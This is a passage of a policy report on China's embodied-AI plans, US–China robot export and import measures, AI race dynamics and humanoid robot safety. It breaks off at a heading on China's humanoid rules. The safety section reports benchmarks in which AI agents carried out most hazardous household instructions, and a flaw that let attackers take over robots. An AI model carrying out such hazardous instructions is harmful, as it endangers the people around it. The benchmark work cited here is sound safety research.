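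*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects similar statements from about a dozen Chinese scientists. Lu Cewu and Wang He call the lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Both have co-founded robot companies, so they would benefit if the government agreed. Tan Tieniu goes further and calls embodied intelligence the only way for AI to develop sustainably. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is more cautious and lists it as one of three routes, along with training models on very large amounts of data and emulating the brain.

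The main argument for embodiment is that physical experience can teach a model what words mean. A language model learns "heavy" from the words that appear around it, while a robot can correct its understanding when it fails to lift a box. Hannas and colleagues therefore expect embodied systems to invent fewer facts and to have an almost unlimited supply of data. However, the data accumulates slowly because a robot needs an hour to record an hour of experience. They concede that a body doesn't automatically lead to AGI, and that much of the Chinese research may only produce more useful robots.

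An AI's body can be simulated. In 2024 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence presented Tong Tong, a virtual little girl who acts in a simulated world. The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, wants an AI to learn many tasks from little data. If a simulated body is enough for AGI, progress towards it does not depend on the number of humanoids in Chinese factories.

Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, makes a related argument about world models, which predict how a scene will change and what effect an action will have. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's "For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence" (2026). *具身智能发展报告 (2025年)* (2026), CAICT's report on embodied AI, quotes him as saying that general-purpose robots depend on major progress in world models. An important difference from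 Zhang's claim is that a model can learn a good deal about how objects move by watching video, without having a body.

### The case for language models first

Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI developer Anthropic, describes a powerful AI without a body in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It could operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and might design robots for itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that robotics is mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms. He expects AI systems to solve that problem once they can do the work of AI researchers.

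On this view, a country that wants capable robots should first build the best general model. Models trained mostly on text and images have become very good at mathematics and programming, so these abilities evidently don't require a body. It is less certain that the same models could quickly master physical work. A better algorithm can learn from fewer examples, but someone still has to measure how a cable bends or a gripper slips, and these tests take time however fast the AI runs.

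Many Chinese supporters of embodied AI accept part of this argument. The neuroscientist Pu Muming says a language model can serve as the robot's brain. *具身智能发展趋势与展望* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls embodied AI one of the key paths to AI's goals and says language models play a key role in speeding up its development. *具身智能的关键挑战和技术* (Hao, Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces how embodied models developed from general ones. The main disagreement is over whether experience from robots will later make the general models more intelligent.

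### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan devotes half a sentence to AGI. In EUCLERA's translation, the government will encourage multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Chinese original, which has "explore" (探索) without "actively".

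The plan's Chinese term, 通用人工智能, doesn't necessarily have the same connotations as "AGI", according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). A commenter on LessWrong prefers the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and says Chinese AI plans have used the phrase since 2017. Another replies that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, which matters because officials' promotions usually depend on the priorities in those plans. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the half-sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but describes "explore" as hedging.

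The next sentence of the Plan calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to develop together, with valuable applications driving both. Elsewhere, the Plan promises scientists and leading companies more freedom to choose their own technical routes, which suggests that the government had not already settled on robots as the way to AGI.

Other policy papers also prioritise using AI in the economy. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, the industrial policy for AI in factories, translated by CSET, covers in detail large models and agents for particular industries. 中国电子报 (2026), a trade newspaper, describes the "AI+" programme as led by applications. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, interprets the Plan as a bet on self-reliance and diffusion, accompanied by a lot of hype.

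Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer see a firmer commitment. They think the Chinese government has made a fundamentally different bet from the US government, and they list AGI among the goals of its embodied AI policy. But for that goal they rely on CAICT and scholars such as Zhang, who advise the government but don't make its decisions. Some local and technical documents connect robots with AGI. The city of Beijing included embodied intelligence among new paths in its 2023 measures on general AI, and in 2025 Shanghai put computing infrastructure for training robots first on its list of AGI tasks. A grading guide from China's National Library of Standards makes AGI the highest stage of embodied intelligence. The national leadership has not settled whether robots are a route to AGI, but some cities already fund them partly for that reason.

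### What robots inherit and what they have to learn

The vision-language model at the base of most robot models can already recognise a mug, interpret "put it on the shelf" and divide the job into steps. It learns from robot recordings or simulation how to move a particular arm. Forces and contact are hardest to learn from the internet, because a photograph of a hand holding an egg doesn't show how hard the hand is pressing. Developers mostly train walking and balance through trial and error in simulation, with little help from language.

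*Gemini Robotics* (2025), a paper by Google DeepMind's robotics team, tests how well a general model can control a robot without training on robot movements. Gemini 2.0 Flash was given images and a set of basic commands, and wrote programs to control a simulated robot with two arms. It succeeded in 27 percent of attempts on average. A version with extra training in spatial tasks, such as locating objects and finding places to grip them, reached 53 percent. With a handful of demonstrations in the prompt, the two models' success rates rose to 51 and 65 percent, respectively.

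A general model can therefore transfer a good deal of knowledge to a robot, and a few examples improve performance a lot. But the tasks were short, and errors compound in longer ones. A robot that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will complete ten steps in a row only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). CAICT reports success rates of mostly 20 to 40 percent for a newer Google system on long tasks such as sorting rubbish. That system combines a planning model with a vision-language-action model, so a good planner evidently doesn't make up for unreliable movements.

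Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tested a world model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The robot receives a photograph of the desired result and chooses its movements by

a* = argmin ‖F(z_t, a) − z_goal‖.

Here z_t is the model's summary of the current camera image, a is a possible sequence of movements, and F predicts the summary after those movements. The program compares many sequences, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out the first movement and starts again. In two laboratories that had supplied no training data, robot arms picked up and placed a cup in 80 percent of attempts and a box in 65 percent. Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan.

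This supports LeCun's belief in learning by prediction, at least for simple tasks. It is weaker evidence for large training grounds, because one robot recording four hours a day, a rate already achieved in Beijing, could produce 62 hours of data in 16 days. Harder tasks will need more data. CAICT cites a Tsinghua University study in which the data a robot needed to grasp objects throughout a larger space grew with the 0.35th power of the volume, so 38 times the volume would need about 3.6 times the data. CAICT also reports that Generalist AI found more robot data raised success on later tasks along a power law. Both results concern robot tasks, so they don't show that a robot's experience would improve an AI's general reasoning.

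Training on robot movements can damage a model's reasoning. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found in *ChatVLA* (2025) that this training overwrites some of the connections between images and text that the original model had learned. To limit this, they mixed ordinary image-and-text data back in and used partly separate components for conversation and movement. Their model scored about six times as high as ECoT, an earlier robot model, on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures. The improvement came from protecting the general knowledge the original model already had, since the robot data added none.

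Researchers could test Zhang's claim directly by training two otherwise identical general models with the same compute, one of them partly on robot data, and comparing them on tasks unrelated to robots. No developer is known to have published such a comparison at frontier scale. For now, the evidence that general models help robots is much stronger than the evidence that robot data help general models. That could change as robot data accumulate, but probably not soon. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University expects physical AI to take about five more years to reach its equivalent of the ChatGPT breakthrough (Ge, 2026, *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*).

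### Chips, engineers and capital

For now, robot models take very little training compute away from general models. Even the large model in CAICT's estimate of the data shortage, with 55 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, would need only

6 × 55 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

A cluster of 100,000 chips that needs 90 days for a frontier training run could do this in about two and a half hours. That estimate excludes failed attempts, simulation and the training of the underlying vision-language model. World models that generate video could need far more compute, and robot makers would then begin to compete with general AI developers for the same clusters.

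Robots use different chips from data centres. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot chip, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it reads only 273 gigabytes a second from memory. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes, so Thor can read it at most 19 times a second. An H200 data-centre chip reads almost 18 times as fast. Many robots have weaker chips than Thor. CAICT found that developers mostly use Nvidia's Orin Nano, which slows down markedly with a 7-billion-parameter model.

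Chinese robot makers rely on Nvidia because it supplies both the chip and the software for training the robot. Its Isaac programs let a developer run thousands of virtual copies of a robot at once. Each copy tries to walk or grasp, and the software rewards movements that work. The developer also varies friction, weight and other conditions so that the learned movements will work on a real machine. According to MERICS, Unitree uses Isaac Lab to train complex movements, and Galbot built a collection of simulated hand grasps with Isaac Sim. Both companies, along with UBTech, EngineAI and AgiBot, were among the first to receive Nvidia's Thor chip.

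A company can replace the chip more easily than the work done around it. To switch, it would have to convert its models, rewrite the code that connects them to sensors and motors, and test the robot again. One alternative listed by CAICT is the Journey 6P from the Chinese firm Horizon Robotics, which reads 205 gigabytes a second and does more computation per watt than Thor. A public robotics centre in Shanghai has developed its own simulator, Ge Wu, which can train 100 kinds of robots with the same code. Robot makers that switched to such products would be less exposed to American export decisions.

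Domestically made robot chips, unlike imported ones, could compete with data-centre chips for space on China's few advanced production lines. The effect would be small at first. One chip for each of the 100,000 humanoids expected in 2026 would equal about 4 percent of the 2.6 million AI chips that, by one estimate, SMIC could make in a year.

Competition for engineers is probably more direct. Both kinds of company can use people who can train large vision-language models, though they don't compete for specialists in gears. Several founders of Physical Intelligence, which develops the π models for robots, previously worked on robot learning at Google. MERICS reports a shortage of 5 million people in China's AI industry as a whole, but there is no good count of how many researchers have moved from language models to robots or back.

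Robot companies also compete with model developers for investors. CAICT counted 744 investments in Chinese embodied AI and robotics by December 2025, worth 73.5 billion yuan in total. That is roughly a tenth of what ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu may invest in 2026. Those four can fund much of their AI work from their other businesses, so a boom in robot shares hardly threatens it. The threat is greater for young language-model companies that depend on venture capital.

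### Redirected research or a new label

When a government makes "embodied intelligence" a priority, researchers have a reason to use the term in their funding applications. A laboratory that has studied robotic grasping for ten years can add it without changing its work. In January 2025 China's natural science foundation included embodied agents in a programme on explainable AI, and a university group could presumably qualify by adding a robot experiment to an existing project. The share of all AI research money that goes to robots, and whether the recipients previously worked on something else, are better measures of a shift in research than use of the term.

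Hannas and colleagues found that Chinese papers on embodied AI have increased since 2023. But the 12 most productive institutions they identified, led by Tsinghua with 43 papers, together published only 199 between January 2022 and September 2025. That is very little for universities of this size, though a narrow search may have missed work under other names. CAICT found more than 1,700 papers worldwide on "end-to-end VLA" in 2025, nearly four times as many as before. Since the term only dates from 2023, some of that growth comes from researchers adopting a new name for their work. Following the same researchers over several years would show how many had switched from language models to robots.

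Teaching and hiring are harder to relabel. Eight leading Chinese universities plan to offer a degree in embodied intelligence, which will require teachers and laboratories. The first four-year graduates will finish around the end of the current Plan. Research is changing direction if the universities take the student places from other AI courses, but it may not be if they add places or rename a robotics degree.

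A state's allocation of training compute would be the strongest evidence of whether it expects robots to lead to AGI, because a cluster cannot train two large models at full speed at the same time. A state that seriously expected this would give robotics a substantial share of its best clusters and test the resulting models on general reasoning. China's public plans contain no such allocation. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告 (2025年)* (2026), a report on the AI industry, describes foundation models, agents and embodied AI as advancing together, with robots extending AI beyond the digital world.

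Even a large shift towards robotics would not prove that the state had caused it. American investors put a billion dollars into the humanoid maker Figure in 2025, and OpenAI has restarted its robotics work, both without a national robotics strategy. Crediting China's policy would require evidence that Chinese laboratories moved towards robots faster than comparable American ones, and that the Chinese laboratories with public support moved first. So far there is little sign that the policy has changed how Chinese developers train their strongest general models.

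## Do the plans deepen international and military rivalry?

In 2026 the rivalry between the United States and China over AI chips spread to robots. Between June and October the US government put China's best-known robot maker on a military list, closed its market to new foreign-made mobile robots and declared robot imports a threat to national security. On 30 November China announced that exporters of certain walking robots will need a licence. Both governments cite security, but both also promote their own robot makers, so it is hard to separate defence from protectionism.

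### Three American measures

The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, known as the 1260H list after the section of law that requires it. On 8 June it added Unitree under its Chinese name, Hangzhou Yushu Technology. Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives two grounds. The first is that SASAC, the commission that supervises China's state enterprises, indirectly owns Unitree, which probably refers to minority stakes held by state-backed investors. The second is that Unitree has accepted government help as a "Little Giant", a label that MIIT had given to more than 14,000 specialised smaller firms by the end of 2024. Unitree's entry does not mention sales to the army, whereas the sensor maker RoboSense is on the list because of its links with the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

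The listing has limited direct effects. According to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (2026), it brings no immediate sanctions. Since 30 June the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with the 188 listed companies, and a ban on indirect purchases follows a year later. Universities and private companies can still buy Unitree's robots. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that a listed company is more likely to be put on another list that restricts American investors. Unitree can ask the Pentagon to reconsider.

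The second measure affects trade much more. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise devices that send radio signals before anyone can sell them in the United States, and almost every mobile robot has Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. On 28 July the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that cannot receive authorisation. CAICT's *FCC issues ban on foreign-made advanced robots and power inverters* (2026) explains that the category includes humanoids, four-legged robots and other machines that move about on land. The category therefore excludes robotic arms bolted to a factory floor.

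The bar in the notice from the FCC (2026) depends on where a humanoid is produced, regardless of the producer's nationality, so it applies to robots made in Germany or South Korea as well as China. The entry names only the robots themselves, while the one for drones includes critical components. American makers can apparently keep buying Chinese motors and gears, though it is not yet clear how many foreign parts a robot may contain before the government treats it as foreign-produced.

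Models that the FCC authorised before 28 July can stay on the market, and their makers may supply certain software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). The Pentagon can exempt new models and has done so in batches since September. It considers whether the applicant is committed to manufacturing in the United States, so a foreign company can improve its chances by building a factory there. The FCC has not ruled out stricter measures for older models. It has already proposed stopping imports of "military-grade" drones that it had approved (Pillsbury, 2026).

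The government fears that foreign intelligence services could use robots to watch Americans or could take control of the machines. This fear has some basis, since in September 2025 security researchers published a flaw in several Unitree models that let a nearby attacker take control of them over Bluetooth. But barring robots based on where they are made doesn't test any robot for such flaws, and an American-made robot could have the same one.

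The third measure is Proclamation 11077 of 28 October, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). It covers far more products than the FCC bar, including industrial machinery and parts, but Mintz notes that there are no new tariffs or quotas yet, and no list of the products that might be subject to them. Officials are to negotiate with trading partners and report to the president by about 26 April 2027. He may then impose tariffs or quotas, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production. Tariffs on parts would raise costs for the American robot makers that the FCC bar protects.

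### China's licences for walking robots

The Chinese rules take effect on 29 December. IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026) reprints the announcement, under which a robot needs an export licence if it meets any one of seven criteria:

| Criterion | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load | 80 kg or more with batteries, or 65 kg without | The same |
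| Stable operation | At 55 °C or above, or −30 °C or below | The same |
| Communication | Radio or satellite | The same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Unitree advertises a speed of more than six metres a second (about 22 km/h) for its B2, an industrial robot dog, so the B2 would need a licence for its speed alone. The announcement's word for radio, 电台, usually means a radio set, so Wi-Fi probably doesn't count. If officials interpret the word more broadly, almost every walking robot will need a licence.

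Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be assembled into a robot that meets the criteria. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* therefore describes finished humanoids as broadly exempt. But the announcement covers four kinds of software designed for legged robots of any type, including simulators and systems for collecting data and training models. It also covers ten technologies, including dexterous hands, navigation and the coordination of several robots. A Chinese company can probably ship a humanoid to Germany without a licence but may need one to give a German partner the system that trains it. It is unclear how officials will treat software already installed in an exempt robot. Movement control technology used in basic research is exempt.

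China's commerce ministry promises to approve export applications that meet the requirements, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026). Exporters whose products fall just short of the control criteria must declare the exact figures, and customs may hold the goods if it doubts those figures. The effect of the controls will depend on how officials use their discretion.

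China had reason to retaliate. Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the FCC bar as protectionism and threatened to respond. The Chinese law firm Han Kun wrote in August that the ministry had already taken reciprocal measures against earlier FCC steps. But export licences are an odd way to retaliate against a country that no longer admits new models. They will matter more to customers in Europe and Asia, and to American companies that buy joints or software. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AP that the licences are part of a wider set of measures that give China more control over technologies in which it leads.

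China leads in robot dogs. 1news.az's *China introduces restrictions on robot exports* cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that Chinese makers supplied nearly 90 percent of the roughly 35,000 four-legged robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Unitree alone had 37 percent. The export licences are a risk for China's own industry too, since Unitree earns 40 percent of its revenue abroad. Its shares fell 8 percent the day after the announcement, according to UA.News' *China to impose export controls on some robots*.

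### One joint for factories and armies

A robot's joint combines a motor, gears, a position sensor and the electronics that drive them. China requires a licence for joints with a maximum torque, or turning force, of more than 200 newton metres and more than 100 newton metres per kilogram of their own weight, if they are specially designed for a controlled robot. A joint exactly at both limits weighs 2 kilograms. At the end of a leg segment 40 centimetres long it can hold

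200 N·m ÷ (0.4 m × 9.8 m/s²) ≈ 51 kg.

The same joint strength could let a humanoid lift crates in a warehouse or a robot dog carry ammunition up a hill. A joint designed for an exempt humanoid seems to need no licence, even if it is nearly identical to one that does, so customs officers will have to judge which kind of robot the designer intended it for.

Sensors and navigation software also have both civilian and military uses. A robot that can find its way through a smoke-filled factory can also search a building for soldiers. Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li told AP that legged robots can climb stairs and cross uneven ground, which helps in industrial inspection and disaster response as well as in reconnaissance and bomb disposal. An army also needs machines that work in extreme cold, travel far from a charger and communicate where there is no mobile network. China's criteria for temperature,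 range and satellite communication identify such machines.

Chinese military writers expect embodied AI to do far more than dispose of bombs. According to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer's summary, PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, describes future robots that would combine sight, sound, touch and even smell and adapt their plans during a battle. Jamming the radio link would do little to stop such a robot, because it would no longer depend on remote instructions. Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026) quotes a more practical view from the military commentator Song Zhongping, who says humanoids could help with logistics but could also be converted into lethal weapons.

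The hopes and warnings about military humanoids concern the future. Reuters reported in September, and again in *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*, that China's defence industry was speeding up research into military humanoids, including systems that combine walking, climbing and handling objects. Such research can take many years to produce usable equipment, and a humanoid that works at half a person's speed in a tidy factory would do much worse in combat.

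Armies have got further with robot dogs than with humanoids. Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, and the PLA displayed four-legged robots at its parade in Beijing in September 2025. In the United States, Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida has used robot dogs from the American firm Ghost Robotics for regular patrols since 2021. US Marines in California tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree Go1 in September 2023, and the US Army tested one with an AI-assisted rifle in Saudi Arabia in 2024. The armed robots were experiments, and neither country is known to have humanoids in regular military service.

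In October 2022, Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. The Marines' trial shows that such a pledge can achieve little, because any buyer can attach a weapon later.

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying that the policy gives the PLA access to expertise from companies and universities "that appear to be civilian entities". The concern is reasonable, since the PLA can buy robots as easily as any other customer. But the Little Giant label is weak evidence against a particular company when thousands of others have it. By using the label as a ground for listing companies, the Pentagon also treats ordinary Chinese industrial support as evidence of a military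 programme.

### How a target becomes a threat

The argument that national plans feed a race runs as follows. China announces that it wants to lead in embodied AI. American officials can't see how advanced Chinese laboratories are, so they treat the announcement as evidence of a greater threat. They then relax or postpone safety tests and reporting duties, which now seem like delays that a rival will exploit. Chinese officials see the Americans speeding up and come to the same conclusion.

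Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) put a similar idea into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice*. In a simple version of their model, two teams compete to build a powerful AI, both know who is ahead, and every gain in safety costs an equal amount of progress. The leader then chooses

s = L / e, up to a maximum of 1,

where s is its level of safety, expressed as the probability of avoiding a disaster, L is its lead and e is the hostility between the teams. At e = 1 a team minds losing to its rival as much as it minds a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind losing at all. If the leader were any more careful than L / e, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

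Suppose the lead is 0.4 and hostility is 1, which gives a safety level of 0.4. If an ambitious foreign plan convinces the leading team that its lead is only 0.2, the team will cut safety to 0.2, even if the plan is mostly bluff. If hostility then falls to 0.5, safety returns to 0.4, although neither team's abilities have changed. The model assumes a single winner, which may be realistic for the most powerful AI, but robot makers in several countries can succeed at the same time.

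Some evidence supports the first steps of the argument. State support was one of the grounds for putting Unitree on a military list, and the American security determination on robots treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a danger in itself. The evidence that fear of a rival weakens safety rules concerns AI models rather than robots. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No government is known to have weakened a safety rule for robots because of another country's plan. China even proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids in the same week that it announced the export licences, Global Times (2026) reports.

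### Different aims, expensive robots and shared parts

The two countries may also be pursuing different aims. If robots make Chinese factories more productive, American developers of language models lose little. This objection was more convincing before July. NDTV Profit, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the FCC bar as part of a shift among American officials towards treating humanoids as a strategic AI capability. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer also think that other countries could come to depend on Chinese robots even more than on Chinese solar panels. Such dependence would worry the US government even if the robots were never armed.

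Protection may slow both countries. American start-ups and university laboratories use Chinese robots because they are cheap, and Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) warns that the ban could cut off their supply. NDTV Profit puts the price of a four-legged Unitree robot at about 4,600 dollars and that of a comparable American machine at nearly 278,000. The second price is probably for a heavily equipped model, since Boston Dynamics began selling its Spot robot for 74,500 dollars in 2020. Even at that lower price, a laboratory could buy 16 Unitree robots for the price of one Spot.

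The damage will come gradually because laboratories can still buy models that the FCC has already authorised. But by 2029, American students might be working with designs from 2026 while students elsewhere use newer ones. Some American manufacturers welcome the ban, and a protected market could bring them enough orders to lower their prices. Humanoid Guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers* reports that Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia expects the overall effect to be "minimal" because many Chinese suppliers had modest hopes for the American market and are turning to Europe. His reasoning applies to the suppliers, but American laboratories can't turn to Europe so easily.

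China and the United States depend on each other for robot parts, so a complete break would be expensive and both governments have a reason for restraint. The same dependence also lets each put pressure on the other. Reuters notes that China has a near-monopoly in many robot supply chains, while many Chinese humanoids run on Nvidia chips. Nvidia announced a research partnership with Unitree shortly before the FCC bar. So far both governments have left some of the most important trade alone. The FCC did not list robot components, and China exempted most finished humanoids. But both now have the means to go further, since China can refuse licences for strong joints and the American proclamation allows tariffs on parts.

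### Is there still room to slow down?

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for slower development of the strongest models. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit such evaluators too, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, as ANI reported in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (2026). Two weeks after Amodei's essay, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' "Trump and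 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel" (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping had just agreed in Washington to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The channel is part of a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

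The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's vaguer account has Xi calling for AI to remain under human control. Neither government has published a definition of "major" or a way to check compliance, so it is doubtful whether the agreement would cover a single armed robot dog. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

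An alert channel can keep an accident from turning into a crisis, and regular talks may reduce hostility, which is an important factor in the race model. Neither requires anyone to train models more slowly. An agreement to slow training would require each government to know that the other was complying. Since the same chips can train models or serve customers, inspectors would need access to the operator's records or equipment to tell how the chips were being used. The two governments have not announced any such inspections.

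The national plans leave more room for a slowdown than politicians' language suggests. Much of what China's Five-Year Plan promotes, such as AI in factories, depends on wider use of existing models, so Chinese developers could train new ones more slowly without putting the Plan at risk. The American AI Action Plan isn't binding, so it would not prevent a slowdown either. Local officials have less freedom. Those in Dongguan, for instance, must fill a quota of robot uses by 2027 and would gain nothing from a delay.

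Large clusters create financial pressure to keep training models. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost their owner $4.8 million a day in lost revenue, or $432 million over 90 days. The owner could avoid much of this loss by using the chips to serve customers while training is paused. The political pressure would be harder to avoid, because a government that has justified land, permits and power lines by the need to stay ahead of China would have to explain why the new clusters should train models more slowly.

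Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese robot licences take effect 12 days before that date. China's commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip restrictions.

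## Which safety rules for humanoid robots accompany the plans, and what do they miss?

Engineers developed most robot safety rules for arms bolted to a factory floor and fenced off from people. Humanoid makers want their machines to walk among people, including old people and children. China has probably written more rules specifically for humanoids than any other country, but none was binding at the start of December 2026. The EU has binding rules for machines in general, while the United States relies mostly on older workplace and consumer law.

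### Falls, unfamiliar settings, cameras and updates

When someone presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, the power goes off, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. If a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.85 metres above the floor, a fall releases about

60 × 9.8 × 0.85 ≈ 500 joules,

as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from five metres. The knees and hips usually fold and slow the fall, and a person underneath would absorb only part of the energy. That could still be enough to break an old person's hip.

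The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 allows an emergency stop either to cut power immediately or to bring the machine to a controlled stop first. With the second kind, a humanoid can crouch or sit down before losing power. But this requires working balance software, and a fault in that software may be why someone pressed the emergency stop.

Learned controllers add another risk because they can fail in unfamiliar settings. In July 2025 a Unitree H1 belonging to the American robot-fighting company REK kicked and thrashed while hanging from a frame, after its operators started a control program designed for a robot with its feet on the ground. In February 2025 another H1 lurched towards spectators at a festival in China before its handlers pulled it back. Nobody was reported hurt in either case.

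In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure, alleges that the company fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door beside an employee. Figure denies the claims and says it fired him for poor performance.

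Conventional robots have a longer safety record than humanoids. Larry Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years, 83 percent of them involving stationary robots. In South Korea, a robot arm crushed a man to death at a vegetable-packing plant in November 2023, apparently because it failed to distinguish him from a box. These cases can't show whether humanoids are more or less dangerous, since few humanoids have worked near people for long. No government is known to publish a count of humanoid accidents.

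A robot may also perform a movement perfectly without recognising that it is dangerous. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They used hospital injury reports and images from robots' cameras to generate dangerous situations, asked AI models which actions would be acceptable, and compared the answers with people's judgements. Even with the best set of written safety rules in the prompt, the model agreed with people 84.3 percent of the time.

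That test measures judgement when someone asks for it, but a robot at work usually just gets an instruction. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024, revised in 2025), Yin, Pang and colleagues gave AI agents 750 tasks in a simulated home. The most cautious agent refused only 10 percent of the detailed hazardous instructions. Newer models probably do better on both tests, but a working robot also has to notice hazards in time, with its own cameras, while moving.

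The robots' cameras also put privacy at risk. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that contractors who labelled images from test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner had shared some of them online, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the testers had agreed to be recorded. A humanoid's cameras capture more than a vacuum cleaner's because they are at head height, and someone may be watching through them. 1X sells its Neo home robot with the option of having an employee operate it remotely for tasks it can't yet do. Perlo and colleagues add that, unlike a fixed camera, a robot can follow people from room to room and infer their habits. A security flaw like the one in Unitree's robots could also expose such data to outsiders.

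Finally, the maker can change a robot's behaviour after selling it. If an update caused one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours of work, a fleet of 10,000 robots working ten hours a day would have about ten failures a day. If the maker sent the update to 100 robots first, it would expect one failure in ten days and could stop the release.

Finding such a fault before release takes a great deal of testing. If failures occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours, a tester needs

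T = 3 / r = 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 hours

without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots working ten hours a day would need 30 days. Strictly speaking, the maker would have to repeat the test after every update that affects movement. Gong Ke, a member of China's national AI ethics subcommittee, explains why this matters more than it does for software, in Science and Technology Daily. A software company can often undo a wrong decision by its program, but a robot's wrong movement may be irreversible.

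### An accident in a care home

Several of these hazards combine in the following hypothetical case. A company leases a humanoid to a care home, where the robot carries drinks and helps residents stand up. One night the maker sends an update that changes how the robot places its feet. The next day the robot trips over a walking frame and falls on a resident, breaking her hip.

Her family will want to know who tested the new version and who has to report the accident, and they will need someone to pay for her treatment. Residents of other homes most need someone who can stop all robots running the same version, preferably on the same day.

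### China's rules for humanoids

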